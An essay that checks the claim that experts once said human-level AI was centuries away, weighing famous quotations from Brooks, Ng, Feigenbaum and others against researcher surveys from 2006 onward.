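# Did experts once say advanced AI was centuries away?

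## The claim and what is needed to check it

Human-level AI is a general term for AI that matches people across intellectual work. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the time of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked in 1950 whether machines can think, and survey teams have asked them repeatedly since 2006. Many people now believe that experts used to answer "centuries from now" or "never", and that events have proved them wrong. People usually cite this to make a point about how far to trust expert forecasts today.

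### What people say the experts said

The strongest version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human level by 2029. In 2017, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil recalled that Stanford's AI department found this prediction "daunting" and held a conference about it. He said the consensus there was "hundreds of years", and that a quarter of the experts thought it would never happen. He told the same story in November 2016 in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, where he gave the consensus as "hundreds of years, if ever".

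Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a much milder claim. In *Rising Tide* (2025), she writes that it "used to be a bold claim, requiring strong evidence" to argue that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century. She says those who disagreed, people with "long timelines", saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years or so, which is far short of centuries. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, falls between the two. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away".

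These versions differ on several points that need to be checked separately, beginning with who counts as an expert. A commenter on Toner's post wanted it to specify that timelines had shortened among people Toner knew in tech circles. The commenter wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and the physicists, who are experts in physics rather than AI, had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes".

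Checking the claim also requires separating predictions that give a date from dismissals of the subject. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in *DeepMind: The Podcast* in February 2022 that ten or twelve years earlier artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common near-synonym for human-level AI) was "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. That reaction doesn't tell us when they expected AGI, if at all. Written predictions also often lack dates. *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, drew on a collection of 257 predictions about AI, including philosophical arguments such as the one that computers cannot think because they lack bodies. Only 95 could be read as forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and few of those stated a probability and a year.

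People also dismissed the worry about AI by disputing who held it, without saying much about the date. In the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that around 2007 most people said only "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger, and that later, after famous scientists and businesspeople had spoken up, they said no real experts in the field did. Alexander pointed out elsewhere that a person can think AI is a long way off and still want to start preparing now, but popular accounts tend to confuse opinions about when AI will arrive with opinions about whether to prepare.

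"Centuries" literally means at least 200 years, but people use it more loosely in conversation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and one of the best-known skeptics, answered a question about machines as capable as the brain. His answer begins with "Not in our lifetimes", moves on to "well over 100 years" and ends with "Maybe many hundred years", and someone could quote any of the three. "Centuries away" can also mean either that the speaker's best guess falls there or that the speaker sees almost no chance of anything sooner.

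### Three accounts of past opinion

In Kurzweil's account, experts said advanced AI was centuries away or would never arrive. People use this account to teach that expert skepticism about a technology deserves little weight. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with flight. Wilbur Wright once despaired that flight would take a thousand years, and in 1903 the *New York Times* suggested one to ten million years, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, which is different from knowing that it is far off. The newest related argument comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, who scored forecasts against the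 previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments), the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. That is a real error, but it isn't evidence that anyone had said advanced AI was centuries away.

A second account says experts always predict AI in about twenty years. Its lesson is the opposite one, that new announcements that human-level AI is close can be dismissed like the old ones. A version of this account appears in the headline of Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025), above a list of predictions from the heads of AI companies. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the saying on the 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They found evidence that forecasters tend to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, but none for the related joke that they place it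 just before their own deaths. This account and Kurzweil's cannot both describe the typical expert at the same time. Each could still describe some experts, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who think the question is silly.

According to the third account, most experts who answered the question expected human-level AI within the century, usually some decades out. Kurzweil himself lends this some support, recalling that the consensus at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College was 50 years. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported that the panel at a one-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University also expected computers to match or surpass human reasoning in 50 years, although the reporter called the panelists "mostly true believers". People who favor this account tend to conclude that expert surveys are a decent starting point.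 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares predictions from a 2016 survey with what happened next, even calls the accuracy "mind-boggling".

### Definitions and numbers

A predicted date means little unless it is clear what is predicted to happen. According to Axios, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in a BlueDot Impact article on AGI timelines. Systems that meet these two definitions could easily arrive years apart. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which can also achieve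 feats such as creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Toner avoids the term AGI because experts use it in such different ways, and prefers "human-level AI" because its vagueness leads people to ask "human-level at what?"

Surveys need something tighter. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used two definitions that return throughout the literature:

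- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people can.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

HLMI and FAOL sound nearly equivalent, and Grace and colleagues call them "logically similar", yet respondents put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122. Both are harder targets than the one in an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which was a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Other things being equal, the easier target should produce earlier dates, so a comparison between the surveys has to allow for this difference.

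Most careful surveys ask for probabilities as well, because forecasters rarely believe in one particular year. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve, rising over time from 0% toward 100%, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45.

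A 50% date is one for which, as Asterisk puts it, "you're about equally likely to get it too early as too late." It is easy to misread as the year in which someone says a thing will happen. A researcher whose 50% date for human-level AI is 2061 gives even odds that it will arrive earlier, so its arrival in 2035 would not by itself show that the researcher had been foolish.

"Median forecast" can mean the middle answer when a group's dates are put in order, or the 50% point on a combined curve like the one just described. An example with five invented respondents shows how each works, and how either is compatible with some respondents holding extreme opinions.

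| Respondent | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 40 years | Chance within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 90% | 95% |
| B | 25 | 70% | 85% |
| C | 40 | 50% | 65% |
| D | 300 | 10% | 15% |
| E | never | 0% | 0% |
| Group average | (none) | 44% | 52% |

The middle answer is C's, 40 years, and it would still be 40 if D had said 3,000. An ordinary average can't include E's answer, because "never" is not a number. Averaging the other four gives 95 years, which nobody in the group predicted and which is mostly due to D's answer. The combined forecast is 44% after 40 years and 52% after 60, so it crosses 50% between those dates. That is a bit later than the middle answer because D and E lower the average probability.

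A journalist could truthfully report that one expert in this group puts human-level AI 300 years away and that one in five rules it out, even though the group's median is 40 years. Similarly, a group in which a quarter say "never", as in Kurzweil's figure, can still have a median of a few decades, so the "never" share doesn't show what the consensus is. D also shows that an expert whose 50% date is 300 years away, and who could be quoted as saying "centuries", may still see a one-in-ten chance within 40 years.

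Real groups do look like this. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt), Martin Ford asked 23 leading AI figures when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Five declined to guess. The other 18 gave dates from 2029 (Kurzweil) to 2200 (Brooks). Even the latest date was 182 years away, a little short of two centuries.

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it is made and the date it names. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, so his horizon fell from 30 years in 1999 to 23 in 2006 and 12 in 2017. If someone says "in twenty years" every year, the horizon stays the same and the predicted date gets a year later each time. When comparing forecasts from different decades, it helps to know both the horizon and the predicted date.

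### Which evidence counts for more

One authentic quotation is enough to show that at least one expert said advanced AI was centuries away, but it takes much more evidence to show that most experts said so or that it was the consensus.

A statement made at the time is better evidence than a later recollection of it, and Kurzweil's Stanford story illustrates why. By September 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, "hundreds of years" had become an average answer of 100 years, with 20% of those polled saying never. In another retelling, in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, several hundred experts came, about 80% agreed that AGI would arrive, and they thought it would take a hundred years. The date of the meeting also changes, from 1999 to 2000.

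Documents from 2000 describe a Stanford event that may be the one Kurzweil has in mind. *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* (Zero Powers, 2000), a mailing list post, forwards a notice of a free public symposium on the afternoon of Saturday, April 1. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized it, and the main speakers included Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists nine participants, including the astronomer Frank Drake and the writer Kevin Kelly. Mike Linksvayer (2000) noted on the same mailing list three days later that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain. This left out the people most likely to answer "never". If this was the meeting, a poll of the room would have included any members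 of the public who came, so it would be poor evidence of what AI experts in general thought.

A survey is better evidence than a quotation of what experts typically believed. Early AI research is famous for wild optimism largely because of a few quotable scientists. But when the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in 1972, fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992, and the median answer was 50 years away. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* contrasts this result with the usual story. A survey's value also depends on who responds. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the existing surveys in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He found that the respondents in most of them were mainly people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or whoever had attended a certain conference. The one exception was Müller and Bostrom's survey of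 the 100 most-cited living AI scientists.

Quotations also need to be checked in their original sources. Muehlhauser did this for many published predictions, and reports in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known ones from 1956 to 1973. Skeptical quotations can be exaggerated too. When IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, Brooks first changed the question to when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". Someone who expects capable machines long before conscious ones could give the same answer, so quoting only Brooks's "many hundred years" leaves out the consciousness condition, which may account for most of that time.

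## The case that experts said centuries or never: statements in print

Kurzweil's memory of a Stanford conference is weak evidence that experts said centuries, but there is better evidence in print. Between 2014 and 2019, several well-known AI researchers told readers that some form of advanced AI was, or might be, hundreds of years away. Most of them were responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that machines much smarter than people could cause human extinction, or to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had given similar warnings. Interviewers therefore tended to ask whether the danger was real, and the researchers mentioned dates while answering.

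### Rodney Brooks

Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made this claim most often and most clearly. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that it was "a mistake" to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in "the next few hundred years". He argued that progress had been real but narrow. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, let a machine recognize a cat in a video without knowing what a cat is, and gave it no goals of its own. Brooks didn't expect faster computers to fill these gaps. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and he credited that success mainly to better mathematics.

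Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools more dexterous than a person's, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He thought this would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries". His forecast was for one kind of dangerous AI, a machine with intentions and physical dexterity. An AI could match people across intellectual work without that dexterity, and perhaps without anything Brooks would call an intention.

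Brooks wrote in the same essay that the time scale for human-level AI was "a completely open question". He took Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions as evidence that "no one knows, they just guess". Sotala pointed out in a comment that this is hard to reconcile with a confident statement that such AI is too far off to worry about, because if nobody knows, it could come soon or late. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a January 2015 reply from a research institute that works on AI risk, repeats Sotala's objection. It adds that someone in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but no good reason to be confident that flight was centuries away.

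The MIRI reply also includes an answer to Brooks from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. If Russell is right, AI could become dangerous much sooner, even if malevolent AI is centuries away.

Brooks's later statements are about human-level AI. For Martin Ford's 2018 book from Packt, he gave 2200 as the year by which he saw at least a 50% chance of its arrival. He returned to that answer in May 2019 in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, writing "I wish I had said 2300" and adding that he had been using 2300 in recent talks. Since he was revising his answer to Ford, 2300 is most naturally read as another 50% date. People who report that Brooks named 2300 are correct, but at least one retelling, the blog post *AI has been delayed*, turns it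 into a firmer prediction that human-level AI "will not occur before 2300".

Brooks's argument in the 2019 post doesn't establish a date as late as 2300. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project, had said that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to integrate onto the roads. Brooks reasoned that an AI with all human abilities should be able to drive, so it must take at least that long. A reader objected that Urmson was describing a gradual rollout that would begin within five years. Brooks replied that the estimate was for cars that can drive anywhere without help. Even on that reading, the argument only puts human-level AI some time after 2049 to 2069. Brooks added the remaining centuries based on his sense of how much is missing.

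Brooks called himself "an outlier" among Ford's respondents, and in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* he wrote that his predictions usually run ten or twenty times longer than those of the next most pessimistic person. That overstates the gap in Ford's survey. The 18 answers averaged 2099, or 81 years away, so without Brooks's 182 years the other 17 averaged about 75. At least one of them must have been that long or longer, so Brooks's answer was at most about two and a half times the next longest.

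### "Eons" and "a million years"

For *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) asked AI researchers about Bostrom's fears. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford and a pioneer of AI, said that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" and that "A.I. is eons away." By "such things" he apparently meant the problem of controlling a machine smarter than people. His second remark is one of the few statements from these years that puts AI itself, rather than evil AI, extremely far off. But "eons" is a figure of speech, and Feigenbaum gave no number. Nothing in the article suggests that Khatchadourian pressed him for one.

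Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". He told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I. in the next five to ten years". He added that if the time allowed were "a million years", most computer scientists would see no reason to rule it out.

Etzioni thought people agreed that AI was not coming within ten years and that nothing made it impossible in principle. He said they disagreed about the rate of progress between those two extremes, and when he considered whether the skeptics might be wrong, he answered, "I am not going to rule it out." His only forecast here is that AI would not arrive by about 2025, though careless quotation could make it look as if he thought AI was a million years away.

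Khatchadourian also recorded how dismissive the profession had been in 2009. That year Eric Horvitz, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, held a meeting at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of AI, including the idea that a machine might rapidly improve itself. Bart Selman, who helped organize it, summed up the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The participants were discussing runaway self-improvement, which someone can reject while still expecting human-level AI, so Selman's remark doesn't show that they thought human-level AI would never arrive. They also weren't unanimous. David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

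### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google. His comparison with Mars is probably the best-known dismissal of the period. An early version appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview in which the reporter asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He gave the example of translation programs, which had read far more text than any human could and still translated worse. The reporter noted that this didn't answer the question.

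Ng then said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that Mars might be crowded "hundreds of years from now". He then said that "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", some AI might turn evil, interjecting "I don't know" as he said it. This was a very loose guess about evil AI, which he offered to explain his choice of research topic.

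A much less famous quotation supports the centuries account better. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, an undated interview about his robotics work, Ng said that it "might be hundreds of years or thousands of years" before AI had general intelligence, and that nobody saw a clear way to get there. He was talking about human-level AI, or something close to it. "Might" leaves room for an earlier date, and a range from hundreds to thousands of years suggests that he hadn't tried to estimate one. Still, a reader who concluded that Ng considered human-level AI centuries off would have understood him roughly right.

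### The hundred years for Go

People who want to show that experts underestimate AI often mention the board game Go, which experts supposedly said computers would not master for a hundred years. The source is *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, published in The New York Times on July 29, 1997, about two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. The article contains the prediction "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", followed by "maybe even longer". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, less than 19 years later.

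The speaker was Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whom the newspaper described as a fan of the game. He was neither an AI researcher nor a Go programmer. The reporter also spoke to people who were, including David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time. Fotland said that the brute-force search used in chess was "completely and utterly worthless for Go", but that remark about method gives no date.

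The article does contain a hint that specialists wouldn't have found Hut's guess absurd. A foundation in Taipei had promised $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer was due to expire in 2000. The reporter closed by writing that Go programmers hoped to see it extended "for another century or two". The remark reads as partly a joke, and the reporter didn't name any of the programmers.

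Some later retellings leave out Hut's name, which makes it easy to assume that the speaker was an expert on computers. *Notch one more for computers*, a 2014 blog post, attributes the sentence to the newspaper article. Hut's forecast was about a board game, although the Times presented a win at Go as a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

### Outright denials

A few academics said "never", usually on philosophical grounds. J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, responding to one of Hawking's warnings in about 2015, argued that there are strong reasons to believe computers will never reproduce all human mental abilities. He still thought less capable machines could threaten humanity as autonomous weapons.

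The philosopher John Searle is harder to classify. In a review of Bostrom's book, which MIRI quotes, Searle wrote that computers literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He meant that computers have no real minds, whatever they do. His view doesn't rule out what most surveys mean by human-level AI, because he could still say a machine had no intelligence even if it did every human job better than people do.

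Such denials seem to have been rare among people who chose to discuss the subject. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) reports a poll at a conference on human-level AI in which two percent of respondents said such AI would never exist. That figure is surely too low for the whole field, since people who think human-level AI is impossible don't usually go to conferences about it.

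### What other researchers and the White House said

Khatchadourian interviewed people with quite different views for the same article. Russell, one of the researchers most worried about AI, thought that human-level AI would take more breakthroughs, but that "those can happen overnight". As an example, he said that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told Ford the same story in 2018 and refused to give a date for human-level AI. The Verge reported his conclusion that it felt "quite futile" to put a number on when the breakthroughs would come.

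Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, saw a 25% chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would never arrive. A reporter who quoted only one of those numbers could have presented him as an optimist or as a skeptic. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, said that AI was "far, far" away if the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, but perhaps not if it runs on a couple of dozen general mechanisms. Twenty-five years earlier he had felt that there were gaping holes, but he no longer did. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who told Bostrom he was in the "hopeless" camp, said "No sooner than 2070", which was 55 years away.

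The least accurate prediction in the article was of decades, not centuries. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe what is in a picture would require another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "People shopping at an outdoor market". When Khatchadourian asked about it, Poggio said that the system only made automatic associations and didn't understand what it saw, but he conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he had been wrong.

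Bostrom didn't claim that human-level AI was close, either. MIRI points out that he thought his own expert survey's dates left too little chance of a late arrival. He thought the chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was higher than 10%. Many of the dismissals were aimed at a prediction of imminent AI that Bostrom, the best-known author on the subject, hadn't made.

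The nearest thing to an official position was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council published in October 2016. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive for "at least decades". It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. "At least decades" sets no maximum, so both Brooks and someone who expected human-level AI in 2045 could have agreed with it. But "decades" would have been a strange word to choose if most of the experts the committee had in mind expected it to take centuries.

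### How journalists choose whom to quote

Ford's survey shows why readers hear so much from the extremes. Only Kurzweil and Brooks, who gave the earliest date (2029) and the latest (2200), let Ford attach their names to their answers, so journalists could attribute only those two dates to a named person. Ford told The Verge that people who chose shorter time frames were probably worried about being held to them.

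Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) opens with those two predictions and Brooks's one-word verdict on Kurzweil's date, "Nonsense". The reporter wrote that much of the rest of the field fell between the two. The Verge's reporter worked from the same survey but led instead with the average date, 2099, and described human-level AI as "a comfortable distance away", though some readers might live to see it.

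The IEEE Spectrum headline, which put human-level AI either around the corner or hundreds of years away, also took the two ends of a range. The magazine listed ten contributors in 2017, and only Brooks and the economist Robin Hanson mentioned centuries. Gary Marcus and Bostrom gave more representative answers. Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of deep learning, thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Bostrom found "a small number of decades" credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.

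Journalists also need someone to disagree with whomever they are writing about. In a profile of a philosopher who thinks AI could end humanity, the obvious person to call is an eminent AI researcher who thinks this is silly, and "eons away" expresses that disagreement more clearly than Sutton's percentages. The same appetite for drama also helped the alarmed side. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a journalist posting on Slashdot as malachiorion (2015) complained that reporters were misinterpreting a recent open letter on AI safety. MIRI, in its reply to Brooks, complained that most readers of the coverage probably learned only that Hawking found AI scary. Khatchadourian himself wrote that both sides of the argument had "appeared in caricature".

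Ng has used the Mars comparison more than once, with different wording. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Ng used it again about "evil superintelligence" in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported another version, about "evil AI killer robots". In the Stanford article, the "hundreds or thousands of years" refers to AI becoming sentient, and the words are the writer's paraphrase.

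Each of these changes kept the joke, but most dropped Ng's "I don't know". Those words do appear in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, where someone copied out a longer passage from the original interview. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) repeated the joke to marvel at the difference "only seven years of A.I. research makes".

Repetition can also make one expert look like several. Khatchadourian's New Yorker article used Ng's Mars line but credited it only to "another leading researcher", so someone who collected quotations from the article and from Ng's interviews could easily count him twice.

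### How many experts said centuries

Only Brooks named a year for human-level AI that was more than two centuries away, when he changed his date from 2200 to 2300 in 2019. Ng also said centuries if "might be hundreds of years" counts, and so did Feigenbaum if "eons" counts. Hanson could also count, though his estimate of two to four centuries applied only if nobody copied the brain in software first. Bishop said human-level AI would never arrive. Etzioni, Hut and Searle don't belong on the list of experts who said centuries or never.

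That makes one clear case and at most five in all. A longer search would certainly find more, and some researchers who thought the question too silly to discuss may have privately agreed with Brooks. But these are the quotations people usually cite, and even Brooks, who made the clearest statement, thought most of his colleagues expected human-level AI much sooner.

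## The case that most experts expected it within the century: researcher surveys, 2006 to 2022

Researchers and enthusiasts ran more than a dozen surveys between 2006 and 2022, which offer a way to test Brooks's impression of his colleagues. In every survey whose answers yield a median date for human-level AI, that date falls between about 2030 and 2075. The best support for the claim that experts thought advanced AI was centuries away comes from two polls whose last options were "never" and an open-ended "more than" a set number of years.

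### Conference polls, 2006 to 2012

AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, marked fifty years since the workshop there that launched AI as a field. In one live multiple-choice vote, the organizers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The result people usually quote is that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

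Of 123 voters in the AI@50 survey, 23 chose a date within 50 years, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The organizers later shared these counts with Müller, who had been in the audience, and Müller and Bostrom published them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* describes the number of voters as unknown.

The median vote therefore falls under "more than 50 years", which covers predictions of human-level AI in 2060 as well as in 3000. Most voters expected it within a century only if at least 39 of the 50 people who chose that answer had a date before 2106 in mind. That is possible, but the vote doesn't show whether they did. The word "earliest" makes it slightly less likely, since a person's best guess is usually later than the earliest date they consider possible. Kurzweil remembered the consensus at this conference as 50 years,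 which made the audience sound more optimistic than it was.

The wording may also have produced many of the "never" votes. Muehlhauser warned that people could have taken "every other aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. Two other votes that day support this reading. One was about when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 21% of the 89 voters said never, and 49% said within 50 years or already. The other was about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to do the same, and 14% of 110 voters said never. Apparently many voters thought that machines might simulate human thought, but not everything about human intelligence.

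Accounts differ on who these people were. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes them as a "handpicked group of academic AI researchers", while Muehlhauser thought many were probably college students. Müller and Bostrom mention prominent researchers, graduate students funded by DARPA (the US military's research agency) and a few theoreticians. The counts don't separate the students' votes from the others'.

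The next few surveys mostly reached people who were already excited about human-level AI. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 answers, with a median between 2030 and 2050. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), little is known about the respondents except that they were acquaintances of Klein, who was an enthusiast.

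In March 2009, Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build AGI. All but four did AI research, and six were PhD students. Respondents gave dates for several milestones, including the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse well enough to pass as a person. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing it as 2020, 2040 and 2075. A machine could arguably pass by making convincing small talk, which is much easier than matching people across intellectual work, but the median date for a 50% chance of Nobel-quality research was only five years later, 2045.

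Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, concluded that most of the 21 experts they surveyed at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected human-level AI within the coming decades. Few skeptics attend such conferences, though a later poll did find some. Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed participants in the 2011 edition of the conference, which had over 200 registrations, and 60 people answered. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. The others, a little over 10%, expected it later or not at all.

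A conference in Oxford in January 2011 drew a more mixed crowd of philosophers, computer scientists, AI researchers and others. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms there for their *Machine Intelligence Survey*, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as "one that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be developed, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Respondents could also answer "never".

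The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. A quarter of the dates were 2040 or earlier, a quarter were 2080 or later, and the latest was 3050. Two of the 35 respondents implied that human-level AI was impossible. The median date for a 90% chance was 2150, 139 years after the survey. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt" because the group was small and self-selected.

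Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of whom worked on AGI. He asked only about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. As a group, they gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, the earliest 50% date of the period.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted to know whether enthusiasts and mainstream researchers really disagreed, so in 2012 and 2013 they sent the same questionnaire to four groups:

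- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of big claims about AI (43 of 88 answered, or 49%);
- participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford (72 of 111, or 65%);
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250, or 10%);
- the 100 most-cited living AI researchers (29 answered, or 29%).

Respondents picked the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that there would be a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They assumed no major disruption to science and could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

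The median date for a 50% chance was 2048 for the philosophy conference, 2040 for the AGI conferences, and 2050 for both the Greek association and the most-cited researchers. For all respondents combined, it was 2040. The published paper gives 2050 for the most-cited researchers, but AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040. This looks like a copying error, because all three of its dates for that group are identical to those for the combined sample.

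Seven of the 170 respondents (4%) ticked "never" for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 28 (16.5%) ticked it for a 90% chance. The larger figure is easy to misquote, because a person who ticked "never" there may still think human-level AI will probably arrive, just not with 90% confidence. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out when they calculated the medians. This hardly matters for the 50% date, because including the seven shifts the median by only three or four respondents. Including the 28 shifts the median for the 90% date by 14 respondents, so the published median of 2075 is somewhat too early.

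When asked early in the questionnaire which research approaches might contribute to such a machine, almost 18% of respondents chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is about 30 people, over four times as many as the 4% who ticked "never" for a 50% chance. Some of them may have meant that no single method would be enough. If they meant it literally, the survey had more skeptics than that 4%, and some of them still gave a year.

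### Etzioni's poll and the headlines about it

Bostrom used these results in *Superintelligence*, and Etzioni, who had told The New Yorker about the "Frankenstein complex", doubted that they represented the field. In March 2016 the main professional association for AI researchers, AAAI, emailed a one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honored for long and significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them answered, or 41%. The poll gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The results were:

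- in the next 10 years: nobody;
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%;
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%;
- never: 25%.

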